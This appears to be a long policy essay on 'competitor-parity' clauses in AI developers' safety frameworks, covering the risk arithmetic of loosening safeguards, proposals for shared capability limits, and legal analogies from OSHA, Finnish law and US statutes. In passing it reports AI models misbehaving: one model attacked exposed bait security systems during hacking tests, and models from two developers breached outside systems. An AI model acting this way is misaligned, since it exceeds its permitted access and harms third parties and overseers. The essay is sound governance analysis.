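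The framework's disclosure rules offer some protection. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model, along with any other decisive context about the model's development or capabilities. An honest account would have to mention a rival's model if it had been decisive, but OpenAI could more easily leave out a factor that only contributed.

Rivals' releases have less effect on the framework's threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so later models from other companies cannot make a new one look harmless by comparison. If the baseline were the present day, each dangerous release would make it harder to classify the next one as dangerous. The cybersecurity threshold has no baseline date. A model reaches High there by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations,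 and a developer could argue that a rival's model had already removed them.

### From exception to structure at Anthropic

Anthropic no longer needs to invoke an exception, because its February 2026 policy turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old clause, the safeguards applied until Anthropic had evidence that a competitor was behaving dangerously. Now they do not bind Anthropic unless other developers adopt them too.

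The new policy does keep some commitments to delay, and the most important of them depends on Anthropic's position relative to other developers. If the company judges that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, it commits to delaying while it makes the risk manageable. The commitment ends once it no longer believes it has that lead. A developer that is well ahead can pause without letting another take the lead, but under this clause the delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if Anthropic's model is no less dangerous.

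It is also hard for anyone to check whether Anthropic has a lead, because that depends on what other companies have built but not released, which they keep secret. A developer that wants to proceed has a motive to think its rivals are close behind, and caution about unknown competitors will lead it to the same conclusion. Uncertainty about the lead therefore tends to remove Anthropic's duty to wait. Rivals' secrecy is a problem for OpenAI's clause too, but OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct before it can loosen anything, so uncertainty makes the clause harder to use.

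In return, the company has taken on more reporting. Anthropic (2026) says the new policy introduces public roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The public may learn more from regular reports than from an exception that is never used. But the reports do not show when a rival's conduct changes a decision, as an announcement under METR's clause would have done.

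Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July. None of the first three revisions restored a rival-based exception or made the industry recommendations binding. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic could already do this, so the clarification is useful mainly as a reply to anyone who might read the policy as a promise to keep up with competitors. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

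### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind took a similar approach a year before Anthropic. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, arguing that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted something similar. It added that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. This provision is shorter and looser than any clause of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It does not specify how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much, or what Google DeepMind would tell the public if it decided not to adopt a safeguard.

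Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison into its definition of danger by considering whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If people could already do the same thing with other tools, including other companies' models, the new model falls outside the most serious category. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its own criteria, which require a danger to be "net new". The 2021 date in OpenAI's version makes a large difference because it keeps the comparison from changing as new products reach the market.

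A definition like Meta's is more permissive than an exception in that it can leave the developer with no departure from its rules to justify. When a developer uses an exception, others can see that it isn't doing what the rule requires and can ask it to explain why. If a rival's release means that a model no longer counts as dangerous under the definition, the developer is still complying with its framework in full. However, Meta's approach avoids treating a model as a grave threat when it adds nothing to what people can already do, which leaves more effort for real dangers.

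Developers have less freedom to excuse themselves in documents they write for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, one such document, contains no competitor-parity clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk".

The Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters, where a model risks materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would fall within its scope, despite being too small for the first condition of section 4.3. OpenAI could therefore satisfy its own competitor clause and still be unable to release the model under the Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators.

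That is a real constraint, but not a complete one. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments. Its lowest tier for cyberattack covers models that give help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and a powerful model that anyone can download is arguably such a resource. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year in light of new industry practices, among other things. If practices weakened across the industry, that review could weaken OpenAI's framework too, even without a clause about rivals.

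### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer is known to have invoked a competitor-parity clause. Anthropic had one from October 2024 to February 2026, and its log of policy changes lists no use of it. OpenAI has not announced an adjustment under section 4.3, which requires it to announce any it makes.

The best test so far was the release of Astra. OpenAI had strong reasons to want an exception in August 2026. It had paused training runs and was adding new safeguards, including monitoring that it estimated increased the monitored models' use of computing power by about 20 percent. A competitor that skipped such monitoring would have had a considerable advantage. Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI felt an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Axios reported.

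Yet OpenAI did not mention a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason for releasing Astra in either of its announcements about the model. On September 1, two days before the release, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It said that Astra's safeguards were enough to minimize the risk of severe harm, and it described its own tests in support. In one of them, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Sol, without its usual protections, went after the bait in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

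This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, so it did not need an exception. A harder test would be if the safeguards were plainly not ready and a rival's model was already on sale. Outsiders also cannot rule out that the baseline risk from other models influenced the Safety Advisory Group's judgment, since section 4.2 allows this in any release.

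The clauses may also have gone unused because developers had easier ways to loosen their rules. Anthropic's log has several examples. In 2024 the company completed a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval its policy allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Until May 2025, its security standard required protection against all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic then widened the exception to cover any insider who was either sophisticated or under a state's control, and called this a minor revision.

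Both changes weakened a requirement, though either may have been sensible. Anthropic made them by amendment, without having to show that a rival had done anything. If it had used the competitor clause in force in May 2025 instead, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and lobby the government.

The larger rewrites also came soon after the companies had assessed how close their models were to important thresholds. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and involved judgments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced its policy two weeks later. OpenAI announced its own rewrite eleven days after determining that Astra might be at the Critical level. Revising rules when they begin to apply is not suspicious, because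 that is when a company learns the most about them, but it is also when the company has the most to gain from weakening them.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, saying it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The announcement focused on stronger monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security throughout training. It gave no date for the new text and did not mention the competitor clause. According to Axios, most of the framework dates from 2023. The competitor clause was added later, so its age is no reason to expect OpenAI to drop it.

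OpenAI then released Astra under its 2025 framework, which it had already decided to replace. When it drafted that framework, none of its models were at the Critical level, the strictest category, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. The company restarted its large training run on August 28, rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, using the 2025 thresholds. Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, but OpenAI did not break its rules by releasing it, because it had not committed to updating the framework first.

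OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models at each stage from research to release. By early December OpenAI had still not published a successor to the 2025 framework, so section 4.3 appears to remain in force, alongside the less restrictive provision in section 4.2. The new version could keep the clause, tighten it, or follow Anthropic in making the strictest safeguards depend on what the industry does. The last option would make the clause unnecessary, along with the public acknowledgement and the floor it requires.

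The table compares the provisions that developers have adopted.

| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | Disclosure when a rival's conduct matters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 to October 2024 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible | None |
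| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The overall level of risk from AI, including Anthropic's own systems | None |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None needed for the industry recommendations; the main commitment to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with no separate announcement | Whatever Anthropic commits to do regardless of others |
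| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The fact of the adjustment, and information to show that its safeguards are still stronger | Above the other developer's safeguards, with no meaningful rise in the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | None; other companies' models are one factor in every decision on safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Only the general reasons for deployment | None tied to rivals; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk |
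| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No competitor exception | OpenAI | Not applicable | Risk within levels that OpenAI judges acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind | None specified | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the same attack possible | Meta | None specified | None tied to rivals |

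## Does a rival's riskier system justify lower safeguards?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's February 2026 rewrite by arguing that it made no sense to stop and lose relevance while others went ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It contains most of the argument for competitor-parity clauses, which runs like this:

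1. A rival has built or released a dangerous system with weak safeguards, and so has already raised the risk to the world.
2. Another developer's system would therefore add little risk, even with weaker safeguards than it had promised.
3. Holding back would cost that developer influence and the ability to do safety research.
4. The developer can tell when all this is true.
5. So it may lower its safeguards.

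The claim about the rival is the easiest to accept, because a sufficiently reckless release can make the world more dangerous. But the danger may not last. A company can patch or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. The argument is much stronger in the second case, but none of the clauses distinguishes between the two.

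### How much a second dangerous system adds

If a rival's model will help someone make a toxin, that person can use it when a second developer's model refuses. The second developer's safeguards then stop hardly anybody, but still inconvenience honest biologists. OpenAI gives this reason in its clause, writing that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

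But even for misuse, one system is rarely a perfect substitute for another. The rival's model may be less capable, so that people who fail with it would succeed with a better one. It may also be harder to access, or its owner may monitor users more closely. Let *r* be the yearly risk of a catastrophe through the developer's own system after it loosens its safeguards, and *s* the share of that risk that would have existed anyway through the rival's. Loosening the safeguards then adds roughly *r*(1 − *s*) to the total yearly risk. If *r* is 1.9 percent and *s* is 90 percent, it adds about 0.2 percentage points. If *s* is 50 percent, it adds about 0.95 points. The argument therefore depends on *s*, which is hard to measure and easy to overstate.

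The substitution argument can also prolong a danger after the company that created it has reformed. Suppose four other developers loosen their safeguards to match the rival's, and the rival fixes its model after six months. The fix would have removed the dangerous help from the market if nobody had followed the rival, but now it achieves very little, because misusers can go to any of the four. Each of the four can truthfully argue that tightening its own safeguards would make no difference, although they could remove the danger by all tightening together.

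Other harms don't involve substitution. If a model escapes its developer's control and does damage, that damage adds to any caused by other companies' models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both breached outside systems in 2026, and neither company's failures prevented the other's. For this kind of harm, each new system brings its own chance of disaster, and a rival's recklessness is no reason to think that chance is small.

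OpenAI's framework separates safeguards against malicious users, such as refusals and account monitoring, from safeguards against a misaligned model, such as limits on what the model can reach. But the competitor clause applies to a whole "capability area", so a rival's weak refusals could in principle lead OpenAI to relax protections against its own model misbehaving. A narrower clause would let a developer loosen only the safeguards that the rival's release had made useless.

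### Five developers

In an example with invented numbers, one developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and four careful ones have a 0.1 percent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999⁴, or about 2.4 percent.

The first careful developer now points to the reckless one and loosens its own safeguards until its risk rises to 1.9 percent. The second points to the first and lets its risk rise to 1.8 percent, the third to 1.7 and the fourth to 1.6.

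| | Total yearly risk | Points added | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone loosens | 2.4% | | |
| First developer goes to 1.9% | 4.2% | 1.8 | 74% |
| Second goes to 1.8% | 5.8% | 1.6 | 39% |
| Third goes to 1.7% | 7.3% | 1.5 | 26% |
| Fourth goes to 1.6% | 8.7% | 1.4 | 19% |

Each developer stays more protective than the one before it, and nobody sinks to the level of the reckless company. The total still more than triples. If the reckless developer then shut down entirely, the other four would leave the world with a yearly risk of about 6.8 percent, nearly three times what it was when the reckless developer was operating and they were careful. (With perfect substitution, where the four systems could only help people who already had access to the first, the total would stay near 2 percent however many developers followed.)

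Two of OpenAI's three conditions would not prevent this, because each developer could publicly acknowledge its adjustment and show that its safeguards were still better than those of the developer it was responding to. Only the condition that the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" could prevent it. That condition ought to stop the first developer, whose decision raises the total risk by 74 percent.

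OpenAI's leadership decides whether that condition is met, with advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group. The condition also does not specify the baseline for measuring added risk. The fourth developer adds almost as much risk as the first did, but this is an increase of only 19 percent because the others have already raised the total. If a company measured its effect against the current level of risk, the condition would be easier to meet the later it lowered its safeguards. Measuring against the level of risk before any developer lowered its safeguards would prevent this.

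Chris Painter of METR worried that Anthropic's decision to move away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A series of small, permitted reductions in safeguards by different companies would be especially hard to notice, since no company is responsible for the total.

### What a developer can know

Unlike the five developers in the example, real developers don't know one another's risks. If they misjudge those risks, they can start a chain of lowered safeguards even when no company is reckless.

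Two hypothetical developers both have safeguards that score 80 on a common scale. Each publishes only part of what it does, so each estimates the other's score at 60. Both conclude that their rival is less careful and drop to 65, which they believe is still the more protective level. If each keeps underrating the other by 20 points, it now estimates its rival at 45 and can drop again, to 50. After two rounds, both have lowered their safeguards by 30 points, each believing it was always the more careful developer, although their scores were equal throughout.

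When OpenAI published its clause, Mowshowitz asked in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for stronger wording so that two companies could not each claim that the other was the reckless one. Under the proposed test, the developer's model should be no more capable than the rival's, its protections should include all of the rival's and more, and a trusted third party should make the comparison. Mowshowitz also wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it was doing wrong. This would help because the accused company could then produce evidence that its accuser lacked.

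OpenAI's defenders can point out that it must "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct before lowering its own safeguards. Read strictly, this requirement solves the problem, since failing to find evidence of a safeguard doesn't confirm that the safeguard is missing. But a strict reading would make the clause almost unusable. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, has written that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what protections its competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are. He meant this as a reason against promising to pause unless rivals prove they are careful, but it is an equally strong reason against loosening safeguards on the belief that rivals aren't careful.

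Developers also struggle to measure the danger from their own systems. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model posed little risk of helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either, despite considerable effort that included a randomized controlled trial. A company that can't determine whether its own model is dangerous is unlikely to be able to estimate how much a somewhat weaker filter would add to everyone else's risk.

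If several developers estimate the added risk of loosening their safeguards and all make honest mistakes, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to loosen first. The others can then cite its weaker safeguards to justify loosening their own, so the errors won't cancel out across the industry.

### What holding back costs

The claim that restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage has the most support inside the companies. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators.

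Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, makes the fullest case against promising to pause alone. It has several parts:

- Some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Restraint wouldn't invite restraint, so the situation isn't one in which a generous first move can start cooperation.
- A developer may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that interval, it would look alarmist and might make later warnings less credible.
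- Nobody knows enough to write good commitments years in advance. The safeguards that Anthropic had promised for its next levels seemed to include protecting model weights from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to manage that in the time available without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.
- A severe penalty distorts the evidence. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold means halting work, everyone involved feels pressure to find that it hasn't.

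Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in every circumstance, and objects mainly to promising one in advance.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came to accept much of this. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, they report that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they became more positive as they studied the policy. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that the added risk was small "even when it wasn't". Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option.

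Their criticism of the middle option also applies to OpenAI, whose clause makes permission depend on a finding that the company wants to reach. The third option doesn't remove this incentive either, because Anthropic can still decide to go ahead partly on the grounds that its system adds little to the risk from others. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report, which is a better check than leaving the decision to the executives who want to release the model. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic will be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

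Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break a promise, but thinks it should still lose some trust. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that a company can excuse almost any risk by pointing to worse companies, and that matching the least responsible major rival would be no comfort because "reality does not grade on a curve". Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and supports abandoning it, but insists that Anthropic should answer for having made the promises. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz and Habryka therefore disagree with Karnofsky less about whether the old rule was wise than about what a company owes people who relied on it.

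A more basic objection is that companies treat political support for slowing down as something they can't influence. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were strong public will to regulate AI like nuclear power. One reader, I.M.J. McInnis, answered that AI developers help determine whether that will exists, and that Anthropic's chief executive could strengthen it by calling a pause possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, then by its own logic it should be pressing harder for regulation. Karnofsky would probably reply that the leading companies are the most able to persuade governments. That may be right, but it would justify staying in the lead forever unless the company also decides in advance what it will ask for and when.

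OpenAI's clause met a similar reception in April 2025. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signaling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Neither comment addresses the clause's conditions, but Anthropic's retreat ten months later fits their broader prediction.

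The events of 2026 complicate both sides. In February, Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused since then, but perhaps not because of their written rules, so his prediction may still be right as worded. But OpenAI released Astra soon after its pause, which suggests that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks and still compete. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is too early to know whether the pause Anthropic began in November will qualify.

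Much of the disagreement would shrink if people asked how much a particular safeguard would set a company back. Protecting model weights against the best-funded governments might require years of delay. Filtering requests about biological weapons takes computing power and engineers' time and irritates some customers, but Anthropic built such filters and remained a leading AI developer. A rival's release may give a company a decent reason to postpone protecting its weights against those governments, but much less reason to drop the filters, because the company loses little influence or research by keeping them.

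### Matching upward

Mowshowitz observes that if everybody agreed on what counted as dangerous, the clause letting developers match a reckless rival would create good incentives, because a company that cut corners on safety would know that its competitors could follow and take away its advantage. The threat of retaliation discourages countries from breaking trade agreements in a similar way. But trade retaliation does much of its harm to the country that broke the agreement, whereas if a second developer loosens its safeguards, most of the extra danger falls on the public. The threat of being matched also won't deter a company that believes its own system is safe.

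A clause about competitors can also serve to raise safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition and want other companies to copy it.

Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards to match a rival, and clauses that require it to tighten them, both make its standards depend on another company's. A developer that overestimates a rival's safeguards will spend money on protection it didn't need, while one that underestimates them exposes other people to danger. Loosening should therefore require stronger evidence than tightening. Requiring strong evidence before a company may loosen its safeguards makes the public safer, but requiring it before the company must tighten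 them gives the company a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic's wording requires strong evidence for tightening. The "similar cost" condition also makes tightening easy to avoid, since a company can nearly always explain why a safeguard would be more expensive for it than for the competitor that invented it.

A developer whose safeguards are stronger than one rival's but weaker than another's could face both clauses at once. If its framework permits matching the weaker rival and requires matching the stronger one, someone has to decide which clause prevails. Upward matching alone also can't improve safeguards across the industry very much, because it spreads safeguards that some company has already chosen to build and doesn't require any company to introduce new ones.

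### Agreed limits

If restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals don't share it, developers could try to adopt it together. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would adopt common limits on model capability, and each would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

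Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

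OpenAI's clause covers what one company may do after a rival has behaved badly. Under agreed limits, a company would have less need of such permission, because it could hold back without falling behind the others who had agreed.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards before going further would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it. But the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limit can also move, so a developer would find it hard to break.

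OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure. Perplexity, also called pretraining loss, reflects how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, welcomed OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

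The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And a cap on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

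Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to evade than loss alone, but also harder to agree on. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues for tracking AI's share of the work of building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

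Even with good measures, an agreement would have to settle what the other developers may do when one crosses the limit or never accepts it. If they may cross too, the agreement contains a competitor-parity clause, and the problems of added risk and mistaken beliefs return. If they must stay behind the limit, they face the disadvantage that Karnofsky describes, with a company just behind them ready to exploit it. The answer probably depends on how many developers join and how far ahead they are. An agreement that covered every company near the front could keep its members behind the limit for a while even if a distant outsider crossed it.

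Shared figures on loss would still make false claims harder. Developers rarely publish this data, as Kaplan acknowledges, but if they did, a company that accused a rival of passing a common limit would at least have a number to debate. However, loss measures what a model can do, and a competitor-parity clause also depends on how well the rival protects its model. There is still no agreed scale for that protection.

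## Narrowing an exception before it is used

Drafters in other fields have had much longer than AI developers to work on exceptions whose conditions are hard to check. They have made exceptions harder to trigger, required more people to agree to them, or required a shorter wait instead of waiving it entirely. Two older rules made exceptions for the actions of rivals. US law lets a seller match a competitor's price, and the naval treaties of the 1930s let a country exceed its limits when shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened it.

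### A stricter trigger

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has its own urgency exception, which is much narrower than good cause. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without hearing from the public first, but only if workers face a "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and need the standard to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA must issue within six months.

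OSHA issued nine of these standards up to 1983. They are rare, and *OSHA Emergency Covid Rule Imminent but Vulnerable* (2021) notes that those surviving a legal challenge are rarer still. Opponents challenged six of the nine in court. Judges blocked four entirely and part of a fifth. Only a 1978 standard on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, survived intact.

The last of the nine emergency standards cut the permitted exposure to asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would eventually prevent about 80 deaths. In *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, doubted the estimate. It also thought OSHA could get much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules, such as those requiring employers to provide respirators. The court concluded that even if the danger was grave, OSHA had not proved that it needed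 an emergency standard.

OSHA then issued no more emergency standards until the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 35 years later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Grave dangers very likely appeared in American workplaces during that time, so the exception's strict trigger probably stopped some emergency standards that workers needed.

Neither of the main pandemic standards lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2022), OSHA withdrew its standard for health care employers, except for the record-keeping rules, and the Supreme Court stayed its standard on vaccination and testing. A majority thought that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, and that COVID-19 was mostly a danger of everyday life. The Court let the Medicare and Medicaid vaccine rule take effect the same day. OSHA withdrew the vaccination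 standard two weeks later but kept it as a proposal for a permanent rule.

The six-month limit on OSHA's emergency standards may have a loophole. Safety+Health's *OSHA regulations and emergency temporary standards* points out that one part of the statute tells OSHA to issue the permanent standard within six months, while another keeps the emergency standard in effect "until superseded". Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, takes this to mean that employers must keep complying if OSHA misses the deadline, but the Congressional Research Service describes the standards as lasting up to six months. If Barab is right, OSHA could keep an emergency standard in force by never finishing the permanent one, as other agencies have done with interim final rules. A drafter can prevent this by stating what happens to the emergency measure if the agency misses the deadline.

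An agency can also avoid a strict trigger by using another power. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, as the Congressional Research Service's overview of the statute explains. OSHA can cite an employer for breaching that duty without declaring an emergency. But it must do so one employer at a time, so the general duty is a weak substitute for a new standard.

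### A higher vote

In Finland, a constitutional amendment normally has to wait for an election. Parliament approves it by a simple majority, and the next Parliament must then pass it by two thirds of the votes cast. The drafters wanted to avoid sudden changes and give voters a say. But section 73 of the *Constitution of Finland* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 1999) lets Parliament declare an amendment urgent by five sixths of the votes cast and then pass it immediately by two thirds. The same procedure applies to a law that departs from the constitution in a limited way without changing its text.

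Parliament has used this exception for quite different purposes:

- In January 1973 it extended President Urho Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, by 170 votes to 28. Supporters argued that keeping Kekkonen in office would reassure the Soviet Union while Finland concluded a trade agreement with the European Economic Community.
- In October 2018 it amended the section on private communications so that it could pass new intelligence laws before the next election.
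- In July 2024 it allowed border guards, for a limited time, to turn away asylum seekers on parts of the Russian border, by 167 votes to 31. The government said Russia was sending migrants to put pressure on Finland. Many legal scholars thought the law broke Finland's human rights obligations.

When 198 members vote, 34 opponents can force a wait. Six more votes against would have blocked the 1973 law, and three more would have blocked the 2024 one. No Finnish government controls close to five sixths of Parliament, so a government has to persuade much of the opposition that the matter is urgent.

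Even so, as in California, the vote measures agreement rather than urgency. In 1973 Parliament cancelled a presidential election by using an exception to a rule meant to give voters a say. During the twentieth century Finland also passed hundreds of laws that departed from its constitution, many by the urgent route. Requiring a very high vote protects a minority as long as the minority objects, but it offers little protection to anyone outside Parliament if all the main parties want the same thing.

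### A shorter wait in place of none

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN Act) requires large US employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. It has three main exceptions. One lets a "faltering company" give less notice of a closing if it was seeking money to stay open and notice would have deterred the lender. The other two cover natural disasters and business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably foresee.

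An employer that qualifies for an exception must still give some notice. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *When may notice be given less than 60 days in advance*, the employer must prove that the exception applies, give as much notice as is practicable, and briefly state why the period is shorter. If a company learns that it will have to close in three weeks, it must give its workers nearly three weeks' notice. Under the good cause exception, by contrast, an agency that cannot wait 60 days for comments may skip them altogether, even if it could have waited 20.

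The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars a company with plenty of cash from claiming to be faltering based on the finances of a single factory. Employers must also show that, on the day when 60 days' notice would have been due, they could not have foreseen the circumstances. That fixed date avoids the argument in *Biden v. Missouri* about when to start counting the delay.

Courts have accepted some claims. The Tenth Circuit (2009) excused a grocery wholesaler that had lost its largest customer. Jones Day's *Liquidating Chapter 11 Debtor Excused from Providing WARN Act Notification* (2022) describes how a Delaware bankruptcy court excused Art Van, a furniture retailer that filed for bankruptcy at the start of the pandemic. The court did so partly because it considered COVID-19 a natural disaster, but later that year the Fifth Circuit held in another case that a pandemic was not one under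 the Act. Even a short list of exceptions leaves room for argument when something new happens.

Workers can enforce the duty to explain by suing for up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Maddox (2024), a bankruptcy judge in Mississippi, spent most of a 29-page opinion on whether an employer that dismissed about 2,700 people had given them the required "brief statement". An employer with a good reason for acting suddenly may still be liable if it didn't explain that reason at the time.

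Employers can weaken these duties in a few ways. Under the regulation, practicable notice may sometimes come after the fact, so an employer in real difficulty can give none in advance. An employer can also copy the exception's wording into its statement without explaining what happened. Or it can try to split a large layoff into several small ones, although the Act counters this by adding together related layoffs within 90 days.

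### Meeting a competitor's price

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, in which a seller charges competing buyers different prices for the same goods. Congress wanted to protect small shops from chain stores that could demand special discounts. Section 2(b) contains a competitor-parity exception, which lets a seller defend a lower price by showing that it offered the price "in good faith to meet an equally low price of a competitor". Courts have spent decades deciding how much a seller must know about its rival.

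In *FTC v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court took a strict view of the defense that a seller was matching a competitor's price. Staley made glucose in Decatur, Illinois, but charged customers as if it shipped from Chicago, as its competitors did. Swygert's later dissent in *Vanco Beverages, Inc. v. Falls City Industries, Inc.* notes that the Court found this pricing system illegal in a related case. Staley could not defend its prices by saying that it had copied its competitors' unlawful ones. It had also given discounts because salesmen, brokers and customers reported that rivals were offering them, but it had not checked the reports. The Court held that a seller must have facts that would lead "a reasonable and prudent person" to believe it was matching a real offer.

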